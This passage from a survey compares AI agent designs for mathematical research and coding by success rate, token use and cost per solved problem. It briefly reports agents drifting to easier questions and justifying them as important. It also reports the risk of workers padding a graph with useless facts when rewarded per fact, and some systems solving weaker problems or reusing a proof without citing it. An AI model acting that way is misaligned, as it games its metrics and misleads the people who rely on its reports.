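| The plan has gaps | Revise the plan, then write a new proof |
| The basic approach is wrong | Make a new plan from scratch |

Each action has a limit. In one example, QED allows three proofs for each version of a plan, two versions of each plan and three plans, so it stops after at most 18 proofs.

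An and colleagues introduced the separate plan because models gave up on strategies too easily. On two problems in probability, a simpler version of QED kept switching approaches without developing any of them in enough depth. Its drafts were at most 10 pages long, while the version with a fixed plan produced correct proofs of 20 and 15 pages.

QED solved 5 of 18 research projects, for about $50 to $1,000 each. The solved projects include 13 runs with a separate plan. Ten of these needed only one plan from scratch, and none has more than six recorded proofs. This suggests that most successes came early, but it doesn't show how many of the unsolved problems QED would have solved with a larger budget.

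The success rate per proof differed a lot between projects. For the results in *Lower Bounds for Advection-Diffusion Equations* (2026), QED wrote 66 candidate proofs and accepted 14, or 21%. Across all 18 projects, the verifier running on GPT-5.5 accepted 17 of 214, or 8%, and experts agreed with all 17. If the 197 rejected proofs were wrong, the verifier probably accepts fewer than 1.5% of wrong proofs, which is low enough for the regulator to rely on an acceptance. Whether it can rely on a rejection is harder to judge, because rejecting a correct proof triggers an unnecessary revision.

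In *MechMath Agent Team*, Cao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) applied the system of that name to open problems over two months. The system has a similar set of responses. It reruns a subtask after a local error, returns to planning after a structural one, and opens a new branch with different constraints when it is stuck.

### Local repair in Lean

LeanMarathon, which turns research papers into Lean, has a more definite signal than QED because Lean can check each lemma. Its main file contains every statement, a sketch of its proof in ordinary language, and a list of the results it relies on. Zhang and colleagues give each agent a contract, which sets out what it receives, what it must return and which parts of the file it may edit:

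- The Blueprinter reads the paper and writes the statements and their dependencies, leaving the proofs blank.
- The Target-Reviewer compares the main theorems with the originals and can report problems but not change anything.
- A Worker receives one lemma and either proves it or reports why it should not be proved yet.
- The Refiner collects the reports and repairs the affected part of the dependency graph.

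Once the main theorems have passed review, the scaffold finds lemmas whose dependencies have all been proved and assigns them to Workers in parallel. As Workers prove these, more lemmas become ready. Every edit must pass automatic checks before it enters the main file, including a check that the dependencies named in the prose match those Lean finds in the formal proof.

The Blueprinter tries to split the proof so that a wrong statement affects as few other statements as possible, which Zhang and colleagues call minimising the repair radius. This approach changes the cost *c* of another try more than the chance *p*. A misstated lemma that forces changes to 3 other lemmas wastes far less finished work than one that forces changes to 30.

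Giving every ready lemma to a Worker makes sense when a paper already contains a proof, since most of its lemmas should be true and all of them will be needed. On an open problem, working in the same order could use up the budget on easy lemmas at the bottom of the graph before anyone discovers that a harder one above them is false. On the two papers that LeanMarathon formalised, a commercial single-agent system failed after tens of hours. This supports LeanMarathon's design as a whole but does not isolate the effect of the order.

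### Reassigning workers every hour or two

*Danus* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that works on open problems in ordinary mathematical prose. A main agent directs three to nine workers, and a verifier checks their claims, starting each check with no memory of earlier ones. When the verifier accepts a claim, the system adds it to a shared dependency graph as a fact, with its proof and links to the facts it uses. Workers can then build on the fact without proving it again. If a fact later turns out to be wrong, the system removes it and everything that depends on it.

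Every one or two hours, the main agent reads the workers' logs and the graph, summarises where the search is stuck, asks GPT-5.5 Pro for advice, and then gives the workers new tasks. In the summary, it has to classify each stalled route as either a failure of the method or evidence that the statement is false. The same distinction moved the stopping point from 70 failures to 7. The workers should try another method if the first one failed, but look for a counterexample or a different theorem if the statement may be false.

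The largest run concerned an algebraic structure attached to matroids, which are abstract models of dependence between vectors. Seven workers ran for about five days and produced 3,157 accepted facts. The log also records 636 proof attempts, 151 counterexamples and 25 dead ends. The final theorem relied on 664 of the accepted facts, about a fifth. Exploration normally produces some unused facts, since nobody knows beforehand which will matter, but the large share here shows that the number of accepted facts is a poor measure of progress. If the main agent rewarded workers for the number of facts they added, they could easily fill the graph with true but useless statements.

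A chain this long also needs a very strict verifier. If half of the submitted proofs were valid and the false acceptance rate were only 0.1%, the earlier approximation gives about a 50% chance that all 664 facts have valid proofs. Experts found that one lemma in the finished paper was true but had an incomplete proof. They also noticed that Danus had first solved a weaker problem than the one it was given.

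Rethlas, the single-worker system from which Danus takes its workers and verifier, failed on the same problem three times with the same models and prompt. This is good evidence that Danus can do more, but Liu and colleagues do not report matching the computation the two systems used. The systems also differ in the number of workers, the shared graph and the main agent, so the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from reassigning workers.

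Reassignment also could not supply a missing idea. On a problem about foliations, which divide a space into layers, Danus split the theorem into five cases and solved three. It stalled on the other two until a mathematician suggested a method, and then solved them. In Danus's terms the route had failed, but the system could not produce the right replacement. Liu reports that Pharos has replaced Danus since the release of GPT-6 Astra, though Danus may still be useful with weaker or open models.

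### Agents that choose their own directions

No central program assigns work in the Station, which Chung and Du (2025) present in *The Station* as a small scientific community where agents read one another's papers, form hypotheses and submit code. The original version gave agents an explicit score to improve. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) warn that without such a score, agents may drift toward easier questions and then justify them as important.

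They added two rules to prevent this. After a short warm-up, each agent submits a research proposal to a supervising agent and commits to it for a fixed number of rounds. The supervisor allows a change of direction only in exceptional cases, such as a missing software package. Every 50 rounds, agents also pause for an assessment of whether their work would interest human researchers. GPT-5.5 writes every assessment, whichever model the agent normally uses, to make the judgement more independent of the agent's own.

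Du and Chung took the main question from each of three recent machine-learning papers, withheld the findings and cut off internet access. Six agents, running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each question three times, for 300 rounds each time. They recovered 62.7% of the papers' findings on average. Codex Multiagent-v2, in which one agent delegates tasks to others, recovered 15.4%, and versions of AI Scientist-v2 with different models recovered 14.4% to 20.6%. All the systems had the same total time for running experiments, but they may not have used the same number of tokens.

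The commitment rule and the periodic assessments explain only part of the Station's lead. On a question about whether a game-playing agent forms internal plans, removing both lowered the Station's score from 75.8% to 57.9%, still far above the other systems' 6 to 19%. The mix of models, the shared papers and differences in token use may account for much of the rest.

Committing the same minimum effort to every direction, whatever the early results, is a crude stopping rule. It makes sense when agents can't reliably judge their own progress, because stopping early on an unreliable signal is worse than stopping late. But it cannot make a poor direction worthwhile. Du and Chung report that agents still put considerable effort into directions that researchers find unpromising, and that the findings agents miss often require sustained work that builds on earlier discoveries.

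## What different designs achieve on the same budget

A many-agent system may beat a single agent because it arranges its model calls well, or only because it makes more of them. The results for Danus, the Station and Stellar Colosseum don't show which. Yang and colleagues came closer to an answer with TCSAlgBench by giving four designs the same model and the same opportunities to call it.

### How TCSAlgBench works

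The 398 theorems come from 138 papers accepted at the 2026 computer science conferences STOC and COLT. Claude Opus 4.8 turned each paper into a dependency graph, chose one to four main theorems and collected the definitions needed to understand them. An automated process then removed the paper's lemmas. If a theorem named an algorithm from the paper, the process rewrote the theorem to claim that such an algorithm exists, so the solver has to invent one. The researchers developed the rules for this process on 21 theorems, then read 40 others and judged them all faithful to the papers.

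One of the theorems concerns a program that predicts an outcome in each round after seeing someone else's forecast. The program must do nearly as well as the forecaster would after a perfect correction in hindsight, such as replacing every "70%" with the frequency that followed. To build it, the solver may use any prediction algorithm whose total loss over *T* rounds is at most *α*(*T*) above that of the best fixed prediction, where *α* is a concave function. One solution is to run a separate copy of the algorithm for each value the forecaster uses. With *m* different values, the extra losses add up to at most *m* · *α*(*T*/*m*). The benchmark includes this bound but not the idea of separate copies.

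Solvers work offline and can consult the papers that the source paper cites, but not the source paper itself. Their success varies a lot by field. In five runs of up to ten rounds of criticism each, GPT-5.6 Sol at "max" effort proved 12 of 30 theorems on algorithmic fairness but 2 of 33 on differential privacy. Familiarity with the papers is unlikely to explain the scores, since seven of the ten model configurations did better on papers that appeared after their assumed training cutoffs.

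### Four designs with the same model

The four designs all run on GPT-5.5 at "xhigh" effort:

- **Discussion:** one call writes a whole proof, another criticises it, and the first revises.
- **One-level decomposition:** the system splits the theorem into lemmas, proves them and combines the results. If that fails, it tries a new split.
- **Tree search:** the system can also split the lemmas, and it uses Monte Carlo tree search to choose which goal to work on next.
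- **Planning:** a planner draws up a dependency graph of lemmas and can revise the whole graph after a failure.

Each run allows up to 20 iterations. In each iteration, the system can work on up to six goals in parallel, with up to ten rounds of discussion per goal.

| Design | Proved in one run | Proved in five runs | Tokens per run (input / output) | Tokens per proved theorem, one run (input / output) |
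|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion | 15.1% | 21.1% | 12.1M / 1.0M | 80M / 6.6M |
| One-level decomposition | 18.3% | 23.4% | 25.6M / 3.9M | 140M / 21M |
| Tree search | 19.3% | 24.1% | 27.4M / 3.9M | 142M / 20M |
| Planning | 18.1% | 25.4% | 60.4M / 9.0M | 334M / 50M |

The last column is tokens per run divided by the success rate, so it includes tokens used in failed runs. The estimate is rough because the token counts come from only ten randomly chosen theorems, with five runs each. That sample is probably large enough to show that planning uses several times as many tokens as discussion, but not to show whether tree search uses more or fewer than one-level decomposition.

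Planning and discussion had the same limits on calls, but planning used five times as much input and nine times as much output. Five discussion runs therefore use about as much input as one planning run and little more than half as much output, yet together they proved 84 theorems, compared with 72 for the planning run. Someone must still pick out the correct proof from the five runs, but grading five proofs takes little work compared with writing them.

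One-level decomposition does better in this comparison. If output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens, one decomposition run costs about the same as 2.6 discussion runs. Linear interpolation between the results for one and five discussion runs gives about 70 theorems for 2.6 runs, compared with 73 for the decomposition run. The true figure for discussion is probably a little higher, because early repeats usually add more than later ones. The two designs are therefore about equally good value.

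Planning may be the best choice for someone who wants as many proofs as possible and has the token budget. Its five runs proved 101 theorems, and nobody has tested whether 25 or more discussion runs would reach that number. But proving those 17 more theorems than five discussion runs did would take about 16 billion extra output tokens across the whole benchmark, or roughly 940 million per additional theorem. The discussion runs used an average of 24 million per proved theorem.

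### How the ranking changes with the grader

The usual grader is a majority vote of three GPT-5.5 calls. Yang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 grade the same proofs to test how much the results depend on the grader.

| Design | Theorems proved in five runs, GPT-5.5 grading | Opus 4.8 grading |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 101 | 103 |
| Tree search | 96 | 84 |
| One-level decomposition | 93 | 96 |
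| Discussion | 84 | 72 |

Planning stays first and discussion stays last, but tree search falls from second to third, 12 theorems behind one-level decomposition. GPT-5.5 wrote, criticised and graded all these proofs, so it may have missed the same errors each time. That might explain why discussion lost 12 theorems, but not why one-level decomposition, which uses the same critic, lost none overall. Opus may also have rejected some correct proofs.

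The differences among the three designs that split the theorem are too small to trust. A lead of five theorems is not statistically significant at the usual threshold, even if the leading design proved every theorem the other did and five more (*p* = 0.06). This applies to planning's lead over tree search in five runs and to every difference among the three in a single run. One possible reason for tree search's small gain is that the model's scores don't reliably identify promising subproblems.

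Planning's lead of 17 theorems over discussion is more convincing. It is statistically significant if the two designs' results differ on fewer than about 75 theorems. That is likely, because GPT-5.6 Sol's results at two effort settings differed on only 26. With the second grader, the lead is 31. One-level decomposition's lead over discussion is less certain, at nine theorems with the first grader and 24 with the second.

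### Criticism and fresh attempts

Yang and colleagues' separate comparison of ten single-call attempts with one discussion of up to ten rounds gave these numbers of proved theorems:

| Model and effort | Ten fresh attempts | One discussion |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, max | 55 | 75 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, xhigh | 43 | 64 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high | 41 | 54 |
| GPT-5.5, xhigh | 28 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 21 | 42 |
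| Claude Opus 4.8, max | 7 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, xhigh | 6 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, high | 4 | 8 |
| Claude Fable 5, xhigh | 45 | 38 |
| Claude Fable 5, high | 58 | 37 |

Only Fable 5 did better with fresh attempts. The Opus differences of two to four theorems mean little individually, as does Fable 5's difference at xhigh effort. But Fable 5's lead with fresh attempts at high effort is significant no matter how the two sets of theorems overlap. Fable 5 writes 46,000 to 62,000 output tokens per call, while the other models average 19,000 or fewer. It may already be criticising and revising its proof before it answers, which would leave less for an outside critic to add.

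The Opus results also suggest that the grader is strict. Opus 4.8 at high effort attempted each of 398 theorems ten times, and the grader accepted proofs of only four. Even if every accepted proof was wrong, the grader would have passed only about one in a thousand of the model's wrong proofs. Stronger models' errors may be harder to catch, especially after many rounds of revision.

These experiments allow a rough estimate of how much GPT-5.5 gained from structure and how much from extra computation:

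| Method, GPT-5.5 at xhigh | Theorems proved | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| One call | 3.3% | |
| Ten separate calls | 7.0% | 3.7 points |
| One discussion of up to ten rounds | 11.3% | 4.3 points |
| Discussion with up to 20 iterations | 15.1% | 3.8 points |
| One-level decomposition | 18.3% | 3.2 points |

The first gain comes entirely from extra computation. The second comes from structure, since a discussion uses about as much computation as ten separate calls. The third comes mostly from extra computation, because the longer discussion uses about 20 times as many output tokens, though its procedure also differs somewhat. The last comes from both, since the system splits the theorem but also writes four times as much.

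By this estimate, about half of the 15-point gain comes from extra computation, a little over a quarter comes from arranging the calls better, and the rest could come from either. These proportions are for one model on one benchmark, and each gain is a difference of only 13 to 17 theorems.

### A larger budget without a new design

McFadyen and colleagues tested how much a larger budget helps a simple agent. They ran six models on five tests, using the same loop for each. When the record passed 130,000 tokens, the scaffold replaced earlier parts with a summary. An agent could submit up to 999 answers, and a run counted as a success if any of them was right. In half of the runs the agent learned whether each answer was right, and in the other half it learned only that its answer had been saved.

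| Test | Usual budget and largest tested | Gain from the larger budget | Gain from resubmitting, no feedback | Gain from resubmitting, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 to 5M tokens | 11.9 points | 9.3 points | 25.2 points |
| FrontierMath | 1M to 10M | 11.7 | 5.3 | 7.5 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3M to 10M | 1.3 | 8.4 | 12.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16M to 30M | 0.3 | 12.7 | 16.0 |
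| HealthBench | 16,000 to 10M | 0.3 | 12.7 | 15.7 |

The gains in different columns overlap because later submissions use part of the larger budget. The average gain from the larger budget on FrontierMath is uncertain because the test had only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models. Feedback made a statistically clear difference only on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro.

Without feedback, the gains are in coverage, the chance that at least one of an agent's submitted answers is correct, so the agent still has to choose one. When the researchers counted only the first or last answer, success rates fell on most tests. On HealthBench, models sometimes replaced a right answer with a worse one, but on SWE-Bench Pro they kept correct answers once they found them.

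On tasks that need tools, one long attempt often did better than several short ones with the same total budget. In *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues suggest this is because successful runs at a given task need similar numbers of tokens, at least on a logarithmic scale. A longer run can therefore solve new tasks, on which short parallel runs would all stop before a solution becomes likely.

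Budget can affect a score as much as a change of model. AISI estimates that raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million lengthens the leading models' 80% time horizon on its short cybersecurity tasks from about two hours to 14. If one scaffold gets 20 times as many tokens as another, a large difference in their scores may not be due to their designs at all.

### Combining finished attempts

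Structure clearly helps an agent combine attempts it has already made. Lee, Yen and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, ran eight attempts at each question in six tests of web search, expert knowledge and report writing. The full records were too long for one call, so the researchers gave an aggregating agent tools to fetch the final answers, search a record for keywords and read selected steps.

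| Average score on six tests | GLM-4.7-Flash | Qwen3.5-122B | MiniMax-M2.5 | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 30.0 | 40.2 | 44.0 | |
| Most confident of eight | 39.0 | 49.8 | 52.8 | none |
| Combine the eight final answers | 42.6 | 52.8 | 54.9 | 3.7% |
| Combine summaries of the eight records | 41.2 | 51.7 | 53.9 | 41% |
| Agent that searches the records | 47.9 | 55.8 | 57.3 | 5.7% |

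Every method below the first row starts from the same eight attempts, so the differences between them come almost entirely from how they use the results. The agent's lead on a single test is sometimes tiny. With MiniMax on BrowseComp, which asks for facts that are hard to find online, the agent beat combining the final answers by one question out of 150. The averages are better evidence for the agent, which came first with all three models.

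With GLM, a single BrowseComp attempt was right 27% of the time, and at least one of eight was right 59% of the time. A majority vote scored 33%, while the agent scored 56%, achieving about nine-tenths of the possible gain over a single attempt. On Humanity's Last Exam, a single attempt was right 25% of the time and at least one of eight was right 51% of the time. The agent scored 37%, about half of the possible gain. A likely reason for the difference is that a record of web searches contains evidence the agent can check, while a record of expert reasoning may not.

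Lee and colleagues also found that for research reports, where different attempts had different strengths, writing a new answer worked much better than choosing one of the eight. With a stronger model as the aggregator, the score on one search test exceeded the share of questions that at least one of the eight attempts got right, so the aggregator must have answered some questions that every attempt got wrong. The researchers did not test proofs or one long attempt with the same total budget.

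### One agent compared with several

Researchers often compare a team of agents with a single answer from one model, a comparison that gives the team more samples as well as communication. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) reanalysed nine studies to separate these effects. Among comparisons that tested the single model with both one answer and repeated sampling, teams beat the one answer in 123, but in 53 of those they did not beat repeated sampling. Across 474 comparisons with repeated sampling or a matched budget, teams scored 4.2 points lower on average than the single model. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so the average may not be typical of the field.

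The audit's clearest example is a 2025 study by Choi and colleagues, in which five agents answered separately and then debated. A single answer was right 67.0% of the time on average. A simple vote among the five initial answers scored 74.7%, while the answer after debate scored 71.5%. Sampling therefore accounted for the whole gain over a single answer, and debating reduced that gain by about three percentage points.

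Whether a team outperforms a single agent also depends on the type of task. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), a team with no central manager did 9.2% better than a single agent on web navigation, where agents can explore in parallel. On planning tasks in which each step restricts the next, every team design did 39 to 70% worse than a single agent. The budgets were fixed, so coordination used up tokens that the agents needed for the task.

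The most careful recent comparison on long projects is by Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026), in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*. They asked OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to build whole programs and scored the results with hidden tests. The agent either worked alone or could delegate parts to up to 20 subagents at once. Each result below is an average over 30 randomly chosen tasks. ProgramBench gives the agent a working copy of the program it has to rebuild, while NL2Repo gives only a written specification.

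| Model and test | Tests passed, single agent | Tests passed, with subagents | Cost, single agent | Cost, with subagents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, NL2Repo | 67.7% | 70.6% | $3.02 | $11.56 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ProgramBench | 76.2% | 77.4% | $5.69 | $18.32 |
| GPT-6 Sol, ProgramBench | 69.5% | 71.0% | $1.77 | $5.52 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, ProgramBench | 79.5% | 84.2% | $5.50 | $14.30 |

At equal cost, the single agent did at least as well as the team on both tests. The costs for the two newer models are calculated at GPT-5.6 Sol's prices, so they reflect token use more than actual bills.

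Most of these gains are too small to trust individually. Two runs of the same setup on a ProgramBench task differed by about seven points on average. With one run per task, the average difference over 30 tasks therefore has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so gains of 1.2 and 1.5 could easily be due to chance. The 4.7-point gain with GPT-6.1 Sol is larger, but more than half of it comes from one task, on which the single agent scored 13.0% and the team 87.7%. All four differences favour subagents, so a small benefit is likely, but using them costs about three to four times as much.

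On 16 hard tasks, Lyu and colleagues found that subagents raised GPT-5.6 Sol's average score by 8.8 points, from a baseline of 56.4%. The single agent often stopped as soon as its own narrow checks passed. Prompting it to try out the reference program thoroughly before writing code raised its score by 6.7 points and its cost by 50%, whereas subagents raised the cost by 275%. A few tasks account for much of the prompt's average gain, since its median gain was only 1.3 points, compared with 4.9 for subagents. With GPT-6.1 Sol, which works longer before stopping, subagents added 2.8 points and the prompt did not help.

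Restarting an agent also helped, at least at first. On three tasks, the researchers let agents run for many hours and restarted some of them with the same code but an empty record. In all six comparisons, the restarted agent improved faster during the first hour than one that kept its old record, but it finished clearly ahead in only one. Adding subagents at the same point gave no larger gain for the same money. A single agent can therefore get some of the benefits of a team by checking more and occasionally starting a new session. Studies disagree about which tasks gain most from a team. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026) reports that teams on ProgramBench gained most on easy tasks, the opposite of what Lyu and colleagues found.

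The best evidence for teams comes from Wang and colleagues, whose agents could have their work scored automatically at any time. They compared the best result from 100 independent agents with the best from ten separate teams of ten, each team sharing a forum. After 12 hours of work, the teams won on 10 of 12 tasks and scored 27% higher on average. On a task that involved formalising a mathematical theorem, the best lone agent scored 19.0 out of 100 and the best team scored 54.8.

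Communication helped by raising the typical result. On a machine-learning task, lone agents scored 52.1 on average (standard deviation 11.8), and teams scored 79.0 (standard deviation 8.5). If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 100 agents should score about 52.1 + 2.5 × 11.8, or 82, and the best of ten teams about 79.0 + 1.5 × 8.5, or 92, so the higher average more than makes up for having fewer attempts to choose from. A single team of 100 produces only one result, and it did worse than ten teams of ten on all four tasks where the researchers tried it.

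Differences of a percent or two on individual tasks are not reliable, because the researchers ran only 10 or 11 teams per task, so the best result depends mostly on one lucky run. The large gains are harder to dismiss, but they require a scorer, which an open theorem lacks until someone states it in Lean. How agents communicate also matters. On the three tasks reported, teams did worse than independent agents when one agent assigned all the work, because the others had to wait for it and could share findings only through it. Danus partly avoids this bottleneck because its workers can build directly on one another's accepted facts.

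## Success rates and costs in mathematics

Announcements of AI proofs seldom mention the problems the same system failed to solve. A few groups have published both successes and failures on research mathematics, which makes it possible to calculate their agents' success rates and the cost per success, including the cost of failed attempts.

### Aletheia on 700 Erdős problems

Aletheia is a mathematics agent from Google DeepMind that works in ordinary prose. A generator writes a solution, a verifier looks for flaws and a reviser repairs them. The cycle repeats until the verifier approves a solution or the attempts reach a preset limit. Each part makes its own series of calls to a Gemini model. Aletheia can also search the web for papers.

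*Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports a week-long run in December 2025 on the 700 problems posed by Paul Erdős that an online database then listed as open. Mathematicians reviewed every answer that passed the verifier.

| Outcome | Problems |
|---|---|
| No answer returned as possibly correct | 488 |
| Fundamentally flawed answer | 137 |
| Valid answer to an unintended reading of the problem | 50 |
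| Valid answer to the intended problem | 13 |
| Too ambiguous to grade | 12 |

The 13 useful answers are 1.9% of the problems tried, and few of them were new. In five cases Aletheia found a solution that was already in the literature. In four others it worked out a solution, but the reviewers later found an earlier one. One of these problems was nearly identical to a question from a 2012 selection test for China's Olympiad team. That leaves two problems solved and two partly solved, or 0.6% of the 700. The survey *From Solvers to Research* instead divides the same 13 into five apparently new solutions and eight found in the literature. Feng and colleagues thought that none of the new results would make a research paper by itself, and that many open Erdős problems are open because few people have looked at them.

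The verifier saved the mathematicians a lot of reading, but it passed many flawed answers. If Aletheia had a flawed answer to each of the 488 problems it held back, the loop as a whole passed 137 of 625 flawed answers, or 22%. If some of the answers it held back were right, the rate was higher. Reviewing also took longer than generating. The run ended on 9 December, and the mathematicians took until about 21 December to narrow down the candidates. Specialists then checked those that remained.

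Feng and colleagues also gave the 13 successfully answered problems to Gemini Deep Think, a system without Aletheia's separate verifier. It solved eight of them with about twice the computation per problem. This comparison favours Aletheia because it includes only problems that Aletheia had solved. A fair test would run both systems on all 700 problems.

### The First Proof rounds

The first round of First Proof, in February 2026, was an informal experiment. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) published ten questions from their own research, each of which had a human proof of about five pages or less. Anyone could try the questions for eight days before the answers came out. The organisers did not grade the attempts or check how much human help they involved, so the results depend on what participants reported.

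Google DeepMind's team entered two versions of Aletheia, built on different Gemini models. *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports that both versions answered the same six problems and returned nothing for the other four. One version was right on four of the six and the other on five. At least one version was right on each of the six, although two of the seven experts consulted on one problem thought the proof was incomplete.

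Six out of ten is therefore coverage over two attempts. No person contributed to the proofs, but the team used its own expertise to choose which version's answer to prefer on each problem. Random choices would have given 4.5 correct answers on average. The team published no dollar costs, but it reports that one problem, which a book had listed as open, took about ten times as much computation as any the team had seen before.

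In June the organisers ran the systems themselves. Each system received the ten problems once, with no further human input, and had 24 hours. Before the test, the organisers tried the problems on several public models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, with a 30-minute limit, and none solved any of them. The success rates in this round therefore apply to problems that these models had failed to solve in a quick attempt, but that had human proofs of at most eight pages.

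The table combines the final decisions and costs that Abouzaid and colleagues published for the June round. An answer passed if it needed at most minor revisions.

| System | Answers that passed | Total cost | Cost per pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro, one prompt per problem | 5 | $117 | $23 |
| ProofCouncil | 6 | $3,186 | $531 |
| UCLA's scaffold | 5 | $4,799 | $960 |
| Momus | 1 | $1,014 | $1,014 |

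UCLA's scaffold passed the same five problems as GPT-5.5 Pro alone, at 41 times the cost. ProofCouncil passed four of those five and two that no other system solved. It returned nothing on the fifth because of repeated errors from OpenAI's servers, and the organisers think it would plausibly have passed. The money spent on the ProofCouncil run would have covered about 27 attempts at each problem with GPT-5.5 Pro. Nobody tested whether those attempts would have solved the two extra problems, and they would have left many proofs to check.

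A pass meant that the mathematics was right, but the scholarship in passing solutions was often poor. On a problem about folded paper bands, three systems adapted an earlier proof by Richard Schwartz, who had contributed the problem, and two of them did not cite it at all. The organisers wrote that a human who submitted such a solution would have been flagged for plagiarism.

In October's round, with newer models and new problems, GPT-6 Astra alone got seven of ten right and ProofCouncil got nine.

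### Where ProofCouncil's money went

In ProofCouncil, an author agent writes and revises the proof, and a critic agent reviews each version. Both run on GPT-5.5 Pro. The author can consult a group of three models or send a calculation to an agent with mathematical software. If the critic accepts a proof, a new critic with no record of the earlier rounds must accept it too.

*ProofCouncil* (Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues, 2026) gives a good example of why the second critic is needed. On a June problem in operator algebras, the first critic accepted drafts in seven rounds, and a fresh critic rejected every one. The referees later agreed that the proof had serious gaps. The method still wrongly accepted a proof in matroid theory that relied on an unsupported claim, and it never accepted a proof in probability that the referees passed.

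The costs per problem in the June round show how much of a budget can go on failures:

| Problems | Number | ProofCouncil's spending |
|---|---|---|
| Also solved by GPT-5.5 Pro alone | 4 | $215 |
| Solved only by ProofCouncil | 2 | $1,025 |
| Not solved | 3 | $1,945 |

Failed attempts accounted for 61% of the spending. The average cost per solved problem was $207 counting only successful attempts, and $531 including the failures. The gap is wide because an agent stops early when it solves a problem, but may work on one it cannot solve until it runs out of time.

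Before the June test, Schmitt and colleagues ran ProofCouncil on 30 open problems, mostly from mathematicians at ETH Zurich, at about $213 per problem. Of the 21 answers that researchers had reviewed, five were complete solutions and two more looked promising. Eight contained useful partial progress, four were sound but achieved little, and two solved an easier problem than the one intended. None contained a false proof of the assigned problem. The cost per complete solution was about $900 for the reviewed problems, or nearly $1,300 for all 30 if the nine unreviewed answers turn out to be incomplete.

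People had some influence on these results, although the mathematicians did not guide the proofs. The team checked that each statement was clear and self-contained, sometimes editing it with the mathematician who had sent it. The team also changed prompts and fixed bugs between runs.

### What an open problem costs when failures count

The earlier formula for the cost of one success, *c*/*p*, also works for a collection of problems, where *c* is the average cost per problem tried and *p* is the share solved. Published costs often leave out *p*.

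AlphaProof Nexus, a Google DeepMind system that searches for proofs in Lean, solved 9 of 353 Erdős problems, including two that had been open for 56 years. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026) puts the cost at a few hundred dollars per problem, but notes that identifying the tractable problems took a lot of computation. The system tried about 39 problems for each one it solved. If it spent $300 on each attempt, each solved problem would have cost about $12,000.

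Moalla and colleagues use a similar measure to compare their system, h1, with AlphaProof Nexus, and they state that it covers only successful searches. All of h1's attempts on one of the six problems they selected ran into Lean timeouts, so the cost comparison leaves that problem out.

*FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives each model a fixed budget of $300 for each of 68 open problems selected in advance. The model must prove or disprove the statement in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems and four other models solved none. Counting all 68 attempts, Astra's cost was about $10,000 per solved problem. With only two successes, its true success rate on problems like these could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4% to 10%.

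Less famous conjectures cost far less to settle. *OEIS Open* (2026) uses 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, also stated in Lean. With a limit of $50 per conjecture, Claude Opus 4.8 settled 30% of them in one run, at an average cost of at most $167 per settled conjecture, including failed attempts. On a subset of 100 conjectures with a $200 limit, Claude Fable 5 settled 44%, at an average cost of at most $455 on the same basis.

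| Problems | System | Tried | Solved | Cost per solved problem, with failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős problems in Lean | AlphaProof Nexus | 353 | 9 | about $12,000, assuming $300 per problem |
| *FrontierMath Erdős* | GPT-6 Astra | 68 | 2 | about $10,000 |
| Mathematicians' own open problems | ProofCouncil | 21 reviewed | 5 | about $900 |
| *OEIS Open* | Claude Opus 4.8 | 492 | about 148 | at most $167 |

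The choice of problems probably explains most of this range. Many people have already tried the better-known Erdős problems, and those that agents solve are no longer open. A conjecture about an obscure number sequence may never have had a serious attempt.

In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) tested how models do on ordinary conjectures by taking one conjecture from each of 200 randomly chosen recent mathematics papers. GPT-5.6 Sol tried all 200. GPT-5.6 Sol Pro then tried the ones that Sol had not solved, and GPT-6 Astra Pro tried those that were still unsolved. Both later models were given the earlier failed attempts.

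| Model | Conjectures tried | Proofs offered | Counterexamples offered | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 200 | 33 | 49 | $0.97 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 118 | 11 | 15 | $0.41 |
| GPT-6 Astra Pro | 92 | 11 | 6 | $1.71 |

The models offered an answer to 125 conjectures, and 84% of those answers passed a review by a new instance of the same model. If the average costs were close to the medians, each answer that passed cost about $4. But no experts checked the answers, so the true success rate could be well below the implied 52%.

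Many of the answers also contributed little to mathematics. Of the counterexamples from the first two rounds that passed review, a model classified about 60% as objects a specialist would try first. These included a graph with a single point and the trivial group, which has only one element. The people who posed the conjectures had probably meant to exclude such cases. Such a counterexample refutes the conjecture as written but may leave the intended question open.

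### The Navier–Stokes campaign

In September 2026 OpenAI settled the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians did not know whether the equations allow a smoothly moving fluid in three dimensions to reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's proof shows that they do. A smooth force acts on a fluid that starts at rest, and the fluid forms a vortex that shrinks and speeds up without limit while the fluid's total energy stays finite.

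OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives an unusually detailed account of the campaign:

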